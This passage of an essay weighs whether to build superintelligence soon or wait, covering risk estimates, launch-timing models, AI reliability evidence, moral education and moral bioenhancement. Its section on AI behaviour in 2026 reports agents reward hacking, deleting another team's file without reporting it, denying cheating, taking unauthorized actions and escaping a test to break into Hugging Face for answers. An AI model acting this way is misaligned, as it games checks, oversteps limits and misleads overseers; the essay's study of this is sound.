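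The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. The largest risk was unaligned AI, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from human activity at 1 in 30 each, and other foreseeable human dangers at 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage were at 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural dangers together at 1 in 10,000. Ord offered these as rough judgements that could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

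In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) spent months trying to change each other's minds and mostly failed. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Both groups thought AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

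Most later estimates are at least as high. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. That same year, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book arguing that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

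The tournament's participants also underestimated how quickly AI would advance. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. This mistake is a reason not to trust the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk merely because of their record on other subjects. It doesn't show that the participants' extinction estimates were too low, because faster progress could bring protection as well as danger.

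These figures combine the chance that someone builds the machine with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates the two, and only the second matters for the build-or-wait calculation. Ord put the chance that AI would outperform people at almost everything within the century at roughly even, so his 1 in 10 estimate implies about a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. His estimates for the other risks total about 8.7% over the century, or 0.09% a year.

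The table shows how much safer the launch must become for a ten-year delay to lower the total risk. The tournament's rows are cruder than Ord's because its AI figures are treated as if someone were certain to build superintelligence, and the other risks are the median for all causes minus the median for AI.

| Forecast | Danger of launching now | Other risks per year | Danger after ten years must be below |
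|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 0.09% | 19.3% |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 0.04% | 2.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.008% | 0.30% |

To justify the delay, a decade of research would have to remove only about one-thirtieth of the danger from AI on Ord's figures, or about a fifth on the superforecasters' figures. A fifty-year delay would need to cut Ord's 20% risk from AI to about 16%, but on the superforecasters' figures, even a perfectly safe machine would not quite justify waiting that long. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have a strong reason to delay, while those who think all the dangers are small have little to gain from either building now or waiting.

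If AI is the largest danger, the forecast of human self-destruction gives much less support to the claim that only superhuman AI can prevent it, because much of the forecast risk comes from building that AI. On Ord's figures, a world that never built superintelligence would have about a 91% chance of surviving the century, compared with 80% for a world that built it now, even if the superintelligence then removed every other danger.

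If the other risks stayed at 0.09% a year forever, building now would be the safer choice over any period longer than about 245 years. At that rate, a world without superintelligence would have only about a 40% chance of surviving a thousand years. So by Ord's estimates, humanity may eventually need a superintelligence, but it has a long time to learn how to build one, provided that everyone can be persuaded or compelled to wait.

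### How long to wait

People don't have to choose between launching today and waiting exactly fifty years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looked for the best moment. His rule is to keep waiting as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than the other dangers are reducing the chance of being alive to see it. If the danger of the launch shrinks at a steady continuous rate *k*, the rule says to launch when that danger has fallen to

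*r* / (*r* + *k*).

If the risk from launching a superhuman machine shrinks by 10% a year and the other risks total 0.1% a year, people should wait until the launch risk is just under 1%. If the other risks total 1% a year, they should launch when it is nearly 9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

A different aim leads to much greater haste. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.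 A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait for safety research, his basic model says to launch once the danger has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*),

where *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400). If the danger shrinks by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. The table compares his rule with Binder's at that rate of progress.

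| Danger of launching today | Best wait for the life expectancy of people alive now | Best wait for human survival, other risks 1% a year | Best wait for human survival, other risks 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1.4 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 21 years | 42 years |

The difference comes mainly from ageing. An individual who waits 30 years has a large chance of dying first, but humanity survives the deaths of individuals. Bostrom's argument for a fairly early launch is therefore mostly an argument for curing old age, which would still be some reason to launch early in a world without nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. The argument gives little support to the claim that humanity will destroy itself without a superintelligence.

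The best launch date also depends on how much the machine could do for medicine. Bostrom agrees that it could be considerably later if people became confident of getting anti-ageing treatments without superintelligence. In his basic model, discounting future years of life also tends to favour waiting, because most of the gain lies centuries ahead. He finds the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

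In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's recommendation is more qualified. He wants developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then be ready to pause before using it fully. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, because researchers could learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between several months and a few years. He also thinks the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, which would leave it little time to pause alone.

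According to a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing existential risk, but set it aside. A reader who cares about future generations should give more weight to the last two columns of the table.

The gap between the columns may also affect what developers do. Binder points out that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than is best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that cut the danger from 90% to 15% could persuade a developer to launch when they would otherwise have held back.

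### Whether faster growth makes people safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner first published alone in 2020, is about technological progress in general. It argues that speeding up progress can raise the risk in the near future but reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

Part of their reasoning is that faster progress would shorten the time humanity is at risk. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of dangerous technology before it is safe. If that stage lasts a hundred years, with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 39%. If progress is twice as fast and the annual risk stays the same, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance falls to about 22%.

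Aschenbrenner and Trammell also expect people to become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, because each extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy their wealth matters more. If governments act on these preferences, spending on safety rises and the yearly risk eventually falls. They call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality.

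The model assumes that governments choose policy well and that enough spending can make advanced technology safe. If new technology creates danger faster than any affordable spending can remove it, growth only brings catastrophe sooner. The argument about time applies only to state risks, which accumulate for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. Launching a superintelligence is a step risk, meaning that the danger comes from the transition itself. Going twice as fast doesn't halve that danger, and may increase it by leaving less time to prepare. The model therefore supports general economic growth more strongly than it supports a race to superintelligence.

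The economist Charles Jones considers AI directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger, and Jones considers how long they should continue.

In Jones's model, each further year of AI makes everyone 10% richer from then on but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, and Jones assumes that it starts at six times. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have accepted about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income shrinks somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted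 a risk of about 4%.

A small change in assumptions about the value of money thus turns a reckless policy into a cautious one. Jones also shows that people should accept far more danger if AI lowers ordinary death rates, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does. But AI is the only source of existential risk in his basic model, so the model doesn't test the claim that people need AI to protect them from other existential risks.

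### Whether the danger would ever pass

The ordering argument assumes that superintelligence would bring humanity through a limited period of danger into lasting safety. Philosophers call the belief in such a period the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that the hypothesis has little support.

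He shows how much depends on the hypothesis with a simple model. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk, *R*. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *R*) / *R*.

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to four centuries' worth. Removing all the risk from the present century alone would raise the total to five, a gain of one century. The gain would be the same if *R* were 2% or 50%. On this estimate, a machine that rescued humanity from a single crisis would do much less good than its supporters suppose. To do more, it would have to keep the risk low in later centuries too.

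Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk, including economic growth, space settlement and greater human wisdom, and finds none of them strong enough. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original growth model ties danger to how much people consume. That link is reasonable for climate change, but the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes from what people know how to make, so a society whose consumption had stopped growing could still learn to make a worse virus.

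Supporters of superintelligence can best reply that the machine itself could end the time of perils. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how it could do this. Human institutions lose their purpose as their members die or change their minds. A digital institution could store an exact record of its aims, keep many copies, and have each copy check the others for errors. If it also had overwhelming power, it might enforce a ban on dangerous weapons for millions of years.

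This gives Thorstad the mechanism he asked for, but it relies on a level of machine intelligence and power that he doubts will arrive as quickly as its supporters expect. It also makes the launch more important, because the same methods would preserve bad aims just as well as good ones, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Supporters can add that any constant risk is eventually fatal, so everyone who hopes for long-term survival has to assume the risk can fall and ask what would lower it. That is fair, but it favours any measure that could lower the risk permanently, with or without a superhuman machine.

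### How reliably AI systems behave in 2026

Current AI systems provide some evidence about whether developers can make a machine do what they intend. Much of it concerns reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the way its work is measured. A superintelligence that did this might make measures of peace and health look good without producing either.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes results for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released in the same month as Neon, cheated in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports the rest of the range as 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini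 3.8 Flash.

The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which a user asked an agent to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The best results show that developers can make cheating rare, at least on tasks like these. But at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that carried out a thousand tasks a day would still cheat about eight times a day. Rates also vary between models, and a safe superintelligence from the most careful developer would not help much if a less careful developer launched one first.

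Low rates of misbehavior in one test don't guarantee low rates elsewhere. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and that most would not admit it when asked. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in another British evaluation took unauthorized actions online. InternetUA describes a more serious case from July, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

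A system that behaves well alone may also behave badly among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test. Correct code would fail the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

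In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw the cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

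Other results were more encouraging. When one agent in a team cheated, 61 of 80 others did so if nobody objected, 12 did after one honest warning, and 2 did after two. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI, so how models rank may depend on the task. All of his tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

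None of these rates estimates *p*, because an agent can cheat on a programming test without trying to harm anyone, and a superintelligence that never cheated on one might still have disastrous aims. The results bear more directly on how much people could learn during a pause. In one version of Bostrom's 2026 model, developers test the finished system repeatedly and launch it when the results look good enough. He assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, and that developers usually can't distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one with such tests. Real tests would be even less informative if the system exploited flaws in them, or if developers tested it on its own and then ran it in teams of thousands.

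## Moral education and the slow change of values

A pause before building superintelligence would be more valuable if people became less dangerous to one another during it. The oldest proposal for achieving this is education. The novelist H. G. Wells wrote at the end of *The Outline of History* (1920) that human history was becoming more and more "a race between education and catastrophe".

In *The Salvaging of Civilization*, Wells (1921) compared nations to naughty children in a crowded nursery. They had fought for centuries but rarely destroyed each other until science produced the equivalent of poisoned razor blades and bombs. A real nursery has a nurse to step in, but "humanity has no nurse but its own poor wisdom". Wells wanted to improve that wisdom, whereas I. J. Good later proposed building a superhuman machine to act as the nurse.

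H. G. Wells believed that lessons in kindness would not bring peace without a world government in command of every army and navy. He thought people would accept such a government only if they had learned to think of themselves as a single community. In the last chapter of his history, "The Possible Unification of the World into One Community of Knowledge and Will", he wanted everyone to learn a common history of mankind, and imagined a tenth or more of all adults working in education at some point in their lives. He thought the change might take many generations or only one, and admitted that there were "as yet no quantitative measures of education" to show how much people had to learn or how quickly they could learn it.

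The governments that founded UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its constitution in November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima. They declared in the preamble that wars begin in people's minds, so people must build the defences of peace there too. They added that political and economic agreements alone would not secure a lasting peace, which had to rest on the "intellectual and moral solidarity of mankind".

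Most recent writers on existential risk give education little space. The educational theorist Lipowicz (2017), in *Pedagogical Anthropology as Existential Risk Prevention*, complains that they have a "very reduced idea of education". He criticizes, among others, Persson and Savulescu's view that education is too slow. He sees education as practice in dialogue, through which people find out what others want instead of assuming that everyone wants the same things. He recommends treating others as they would want to be treated, which the philosopher John Gray Cox calls the Rainbow Rule. The complaint is fair, but Lipowicz gives no evidence about how many people such an education would change, or by how much.

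Moral education can have several aims, which is part of the difficulty. Teachers may try to improve how people reason about right and wrong, or how they behave. People can reason well and still behave badly, and only their behaviour affects the risk directly. Wells and UNESCO hoped to change what whole societies value.

### Better judgment without better conduct

Psychologists have tried for decades to improve the moral reasoning of young offenders, often by having them discuss moral dilemmas in groups. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) pooled the controlled studies. Across eleven of them, the programmes raised moral judgment by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile. In the eleven studies that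 measured reoffending, the average effect was 0.03, close to zero.

Even the gain in judgment is doubtful. The average effect was 0.49 in eight studies without random assignment, but 0.03 in the three randomized trials. For violent offenders it was 0.08, based on two studies. Only two studies measured both judgment and reoffending, so it's unclear from the review whether the programmes failed to improve judgment or improved it without improving conduct.

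Scientists' judgment matters too, because some of them could build dangerous things. *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024) reports interviews with scientists before and after discussions about values. Afterwards the scientists brought up many more moral considerations, but the mix of self-interest, social norms and broader principles in their answers hardly changed. Nobody knows whether they behaved differently in the laboratory. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) notes that little is also known about how teachers of research ethics measure the impact of their courses.

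One way to test whether studying ethics makes people good is to look at how professional ethicists behave. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) summarizes a series of studies in which the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors. Ethicists were no better at giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. They also stole library books, and in 1930s Germany they were no more reluctant than their colleagues to join the Nazi party. Ethics may attract people who would have behaved worse without it, but nothing in the results suggests that a lifetime of moral argument makes anyone unusually safe.

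### An ethics lesson that changed what students bought

Schwitzgebel therefore predicted no detectable difference when he, Cokelet and Singer tested whether an ordinary ethics lesson would lead students to buy less meat. Cokelet and Singer predicted that it would. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), they divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat and discussed it for fifty minutes, and the other did the same with an article on giving to charity.

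He was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases (at least $4.99) that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. All the teachers who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so the students might have been following their example. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2019 with teachers of varied diets, the share fell from 51% to 42%, although they had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the lesson.

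They estimated that the first effect lasted at least several weeks, and the pandemic stopped them from following the second group for longer. Andrew Jalil and colleagues followed 215 students for a whole academic year, after half of the classes heard a talk on meat, health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% of those students' purchases to 54%, then rose almost to its original level.

These experiments show that a moral argument can change what people do as well as what they say, at least for a while. But this was an unusually easy case, because the students knew exactly what the argument required, could act on it at every meal, and often had no firm opinion beforehand. By contrast, an officer who ought to refuse an order to launch a missile may have only one chance to apply the lesson.

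### What schools can do to a whole population

Schools can reach almost everyone. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) combined 214 studies with 307,512 participants and found an average benefit of 0.24 standard deviations. The estimate fell but stayed above zero after an adjustment for signs that successful studies were more likely to be published.

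Social and emotional learning, which teaches children to manage their feelings, get on with others and make responsible decisions, has produced similar results. *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools* cites a meta-analysis of 424 studies and 575,361 students, in which the average effect was 0.19 at first and 0.17 in the longer term. *Teachers' perceptions of the differential impacts* cites research that found better social relationships up to 18 years after a programme.

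Larger effects tend to come from weaker or smaller studies. *Promoting Holistic Student Development Through Universal School-Based Social-Emotional Learning in China* (Lin, Huang and Shi, 2026) reports an average effect of 0.56 but warns that most of the 52 studies were small and did not assign pupils at random. *The direct and spillover effects of a nationwide socio-emotional learning program* (2020) reports that a national programme for disruptive pupils in Chile had effects well below the average in earlier trials. Leijten and colleagues (2025), in *Have parenting programs for disruptive child behavior become less effective?*, found that the estimated benefits of training parents also shrank after the early trials and have been stable since about 2000. More rigorous trials explain only part of that decline. A programme for billions of children would probably have effects closer to the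 smaller figures.

A small average gain could still considerably reduce the number of extremely dangerous people. Suppose that willingness to commit mass murder follows a bell curve, and that one person in a million is above some dangerous threshold. If schooling shifted the whole curve down by 0.24 standard deviations, only about 0.3 people in a million would remain above the threshold, a fall of 70%. If a million people could each destroy the world, humanity would need a thousandfold reduction, which requires a shift of about 1.25 standard deviations, roughly five times as large.

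This calculation relies on assumptions that favour the schools. It assumes that the lessons work as well on a future terrorist as on his classmates, that nobody is dangerous for reasons a bell curve leaves out, such as joining a cult, and that better behaviour in class is a measure of unwillingness to kill.

### Therapy for violent men in Liberia

The best evidence that a programme can change dangerous people comes from Monrovia, Liberia, a few years after the country's civil wars. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed 999 men involved in crime and violence, with an average age of 25. A lottery decided which men could join eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts behind harmful acts and to practise reacting differently. Most of the group leaders had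 once been fighters or criminals. A second lottery gave some of the men $200 in cash.

Ten years later the researchers interviewed 833 of the men, or 93% of those known to be alive. Men who had received both therapy and cash scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on an index of antisocial behaviour than men who had received neither, and reported about half as many thefts and robberies. Therapy alone lowered the index by 0.20 standard deviations, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had asked scholars who knew the earlier results to predict these ones, and almost all of the 30 who replied expected therapy alone to have no effect after ten years. They had some reason to be pessimistic, since a similar programme in Chicago schools cut arrests by about half while it lasted, but most of the effect disappeared soon afterwards.

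Nearly all of the improvement came from the quarter of men who were most violent and criminal at the start. Their antisocial behaviour fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy and 1.25 with therapy and cash, while the other men barely changed. This is encouraging, because a voluntary course might attract mainly people who don't need it. In Monrovia, recruiters went to the places where dangerous men gathered and approached them individually.

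The study relied on the men's own reports of their crimes, which is an obvious weakness. During the one-year survey, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know some of the men and checking their answers about theft, gambling and other sensitive matters. They found no clear sign that the men who had received therapy were hiding more than those who had not.

These men became more patient and perhaps better at controlling themselves, but Blattman and colleagues found no evidence that their values had changed. Patience may stop a man from stabbing someone in a quarrel, but it would not stop a cult that spends years preparing an attack, and might even help it. Heynen and colleagues similarly worry that training young offenders in self-control without any moral content may produce more effective criminals. Ćirković's proposal to deradicalize would-be attackers also aims to change their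 beliefs, but governments have seldom tested such programmes in randomized trials.

### Feelings towards other groups

A person can be gentle at home and still want to bomb foreigners. *Prejudice Reduction: Progress and Challenges* (2021), by Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues, reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice from 2007 to 2019. About three-quarters tested brief, inexpensive measures whose lasting effect is unclear. The review also found signs that the published results exaggerate the benefits, and reported that some of the most ambitious studies found only limited effects.

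One ambitious experiment on contact between religious groups took place in northern Iraq, among Christians whom Islamic State had driven from their homes. The political scientist Salma Mousa assigned amateur Christian footballers either to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Up to six months after the season ended, Christians who had played alongside Muslims were more likely than the others to train with Muslims, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city. They had come to trust the kind of people they met on the pitch, but this made little difference to how they treated Muslims elsewhere. To prevent a war, goodwill would have to extend to millions of strangers in a country most people will never visit.

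### How fast societies change

A society's values change, but slowly. The World Values Survey has questioned people in more than a hundred countries since 1981. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded it, argued that people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them, so a society changes as the young replace the old. In Western Europe around 1970, people who put order and economic security first outnumbered those who put free expression and participation first by roughly four to one. By 2006 the two groups were about equal. This shift took about 35 years in an unusually rich and peaceful part of the world.

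Inglehart, Bi Puranen and Christian Welzel used the same survey in 2015 to argue that people become less willing to fight for their country as their lives become safer and freer. If they are right, this change is an obstacle to war. But they credit rising security more than teaching, so we can learn little from the trend about what moral education could achieve. The trend may also reverse in hard times, when restraint would be needed most.

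Scholars still disagree about whether war has declined. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen over the centuries, partly because literacy and reason widened people's sympathies. Lipowicz answers that after the genocides of the twentieth century it is wrong to speak of a moral improvement of the species. The statistics are still inconclusive because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

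No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars attribute this partly to a moral taboo. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the atomic bombings of Japan, but by 2015 only 56% told the Pew Research Center that the bombings were justified.

In a 2015 survey published as *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. Respondents read that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and that conquering the country would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on one of its cities. When the bomb was expected to kill 100,000 civilians, about 56% of respondents preferred to use it. When it was expected to kill two million, or 100 for every American soldier saved, 48% still preferred to use it, and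 about 59% said they would approve if the president chose the nuclear strike.

Survey respondents know that nobody will die because of their answers, so they may sound harsher than they would be in a real crisis. Even so, the answers give little reason to expect that public horror would restrain a president who wanted to strike. If a taboo has prevented nuclear war, it probably did so mainly by influencing leaders and their advisers.

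### Where a change of mind would be enough

Leaders can change their minds much faster than populations can. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to abolish a class of missiles, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads has since fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000. The film was only one influence on Reagan, and Gorbachev's change of outlook probably mattered more, but the episode shows that a few well-placed people can reduce the danger within years. Such progress is fragile because their successors can think differently. Vladimir Putin, for example, has repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons during Russia's war in Ukraine.

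Schools would take much longer to produce better leaders. A ten-year-old who starts a course in 2027 will turn sixty in 2077. Even if the course worked perfectly, humanity would face the same level of risk until then.

Moral education would also have to work in every nuclear-armed country. A nation that taught its children never to fight could tempt a rival that taught its children to fight into attacking. Governments control most schools, and governments preparing for war have the least reason to teach Wells's common history of mankind.

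Moral education has better prospects against harms caused by everyone's ordinary conduct. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so persuading one person in ten to emit less does some good even if the other nine don't. If 51% of voters come to support a carbon tax, the tax also changes the behaviour of the other 49% without anyone having to persuade them. Opinion has shifted this much within a few decades before, which may be soon enough for some environmental dangers and too late for others.

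A doomsday cult would remain dangerous even if most people had good intentions. Voters can support closer control of dangerous laboratories, but the protection then comes from the controls. The Liberian programme sought out dangerous men, yet it only roughly halved theft and robbery among them. Humanity might need a thousandfold reduction in danger, which would take ten successive halvings, but no one has shown that even a second course of the programme would halve the danger again.

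## Drugs and genetic changes meant to make people more moral

A drug can act within hours, while schools need decades to produce a new generation of leaders. In *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), the novelist Arthur Koestler argued that the older and newer parts of the human brain work together badly, and that people will probably destroy themselves as a result. He wanted scientists to find a drug to correct this. The psychiatrist Sargant (1967) wrote in *Into orbit* that, under Koestler's plan, governments would put a hormone in the tap water of whole countries to make people ready to disarm. Sargant objected that no standard dose could change everyone equally, because people respond very differently to all drugs. Neuroscientists have also abandoned the account of brain evolution that Koestler relied on.

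In September 1971, at the end of his term as president of the American Psychological Association, Kenneth Clark made a narrower proposal, which was to treat the powerful first. He would have required leaders to "accept and use the earliest perfected form of psychotechnological, biochemical intervention" (Columbia University Libraries, *Kenneth Clark*, oral history, 2006). Newspapers called this a "peace pill". Clark told the journalist Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974) that the press had invented the phrase and that he was proposing serious research. He wanted the research to be international, perhaps under the United Nations, because he agreed with critics that changing the outlook of only one major power would be devastating.

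The great advantage of Clark's plan over Koestler's was that very few people had to take the drug. But Time's *A Pill for Peace?* pointed out that the leaders who most needed a voluntary drug would be the ones to refuse it, and that anyone able to force it on them would become the real ruler. It also quoted the psychologist Karl Pribram, who said that the people who fight wars are generally rational, not enraged or insane. In interviews published by Columbia University Libraries, Clark himself later called the idea impractical because the decision makers would have to adopt it and did not see themselves as he saw them.

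### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu revived the idea in a 2008 paper and developed it in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. They first claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. A driver could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but most drivers never get the chance to save that many. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox and had to reach every country. Attackers who released a modified virus at the major airports could kill hundreds of millions of people much faster.

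The extreme case is what Persson and Savulescu call ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. The philosopher John Harris replied that someone could save the world just as quickly by killing a madman who is about to set off a doomsday machine. Persson and Savulescu answered that this wouldn't guarantee the world's future, because another madman may try tomorrow.

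They then argue that human moral feelings evolved in small groups where everyone knew each other, at a time when people could affect only their immediate surroundings. People still care most about their own group and the near future, but modern technology lets them harm strangers far away and people not yet born. A few states have had the means to destroy the world since the middle of the twentieth century, and perhaps millions of individuals will have them this century. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science that spreads these means.

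Persson and Savulescu think that moral education works too slowly to keep up with technology. Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates taught over two thousand years ago, yet people have improved much less since then than their tools have. People often know what is right but do not want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness or hostility to outsiders. Persson and Savulescu consider altruism and a sense of justice the central moral motives. They argue that both have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might strengthen them. As evidence of this basis, they cite similarities between identical twins and research suggesting that women on average have more empathy than men. They suggest making men in general more like the men who most resemble women in empathy and aggression.

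They conclude that humanity should urgently look for such methods. In 2008 they added that a safe and effective method should be compulsory, like schooling or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. They do not expect one soon and concede that finding one may take too long.

The claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them is sound, but it doesn't show that people need different brains. Pilots, doctors and cooks could kill hundreds of people, and Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that laws and security measures discourage this. The case for moral bioenhancement depends on such measures failing when the weapon is a virus that someone can make in private.

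### Whether to hold back cognitive enhancement

The 2008 paper compares scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. Persson and Savulescu thought it would be "almost crazy" to buy a ticket. They reasoned that life is already good, so further discoveries can improve it only slightly, while their misuse could end it.

Fenton objects in *The perils of failing to enhance* that life is not already good for the many people who suffer from disease, disability or failed harvests, and who could gain a great deal from science. Refusing cognitive enhancement also risks extinction, because cleverer scientists might find a way to reverse climate change that others would find too late. And slowing science would delay the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu recommend, since developing it would take much more research. Gordon and Ragonese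 later made the same point.

Persson and Savulescu reply that they called faster progress worse in one respect, not worse overall, and that they never called for a pause in cognitive enhancement. They want scientists to use some of the intelligence gained from it to look for moral enhancers. But they speculate that technological progress has been bad on balance since it first made ultimate harm possible, and will remain so until people can handle it responsibly.

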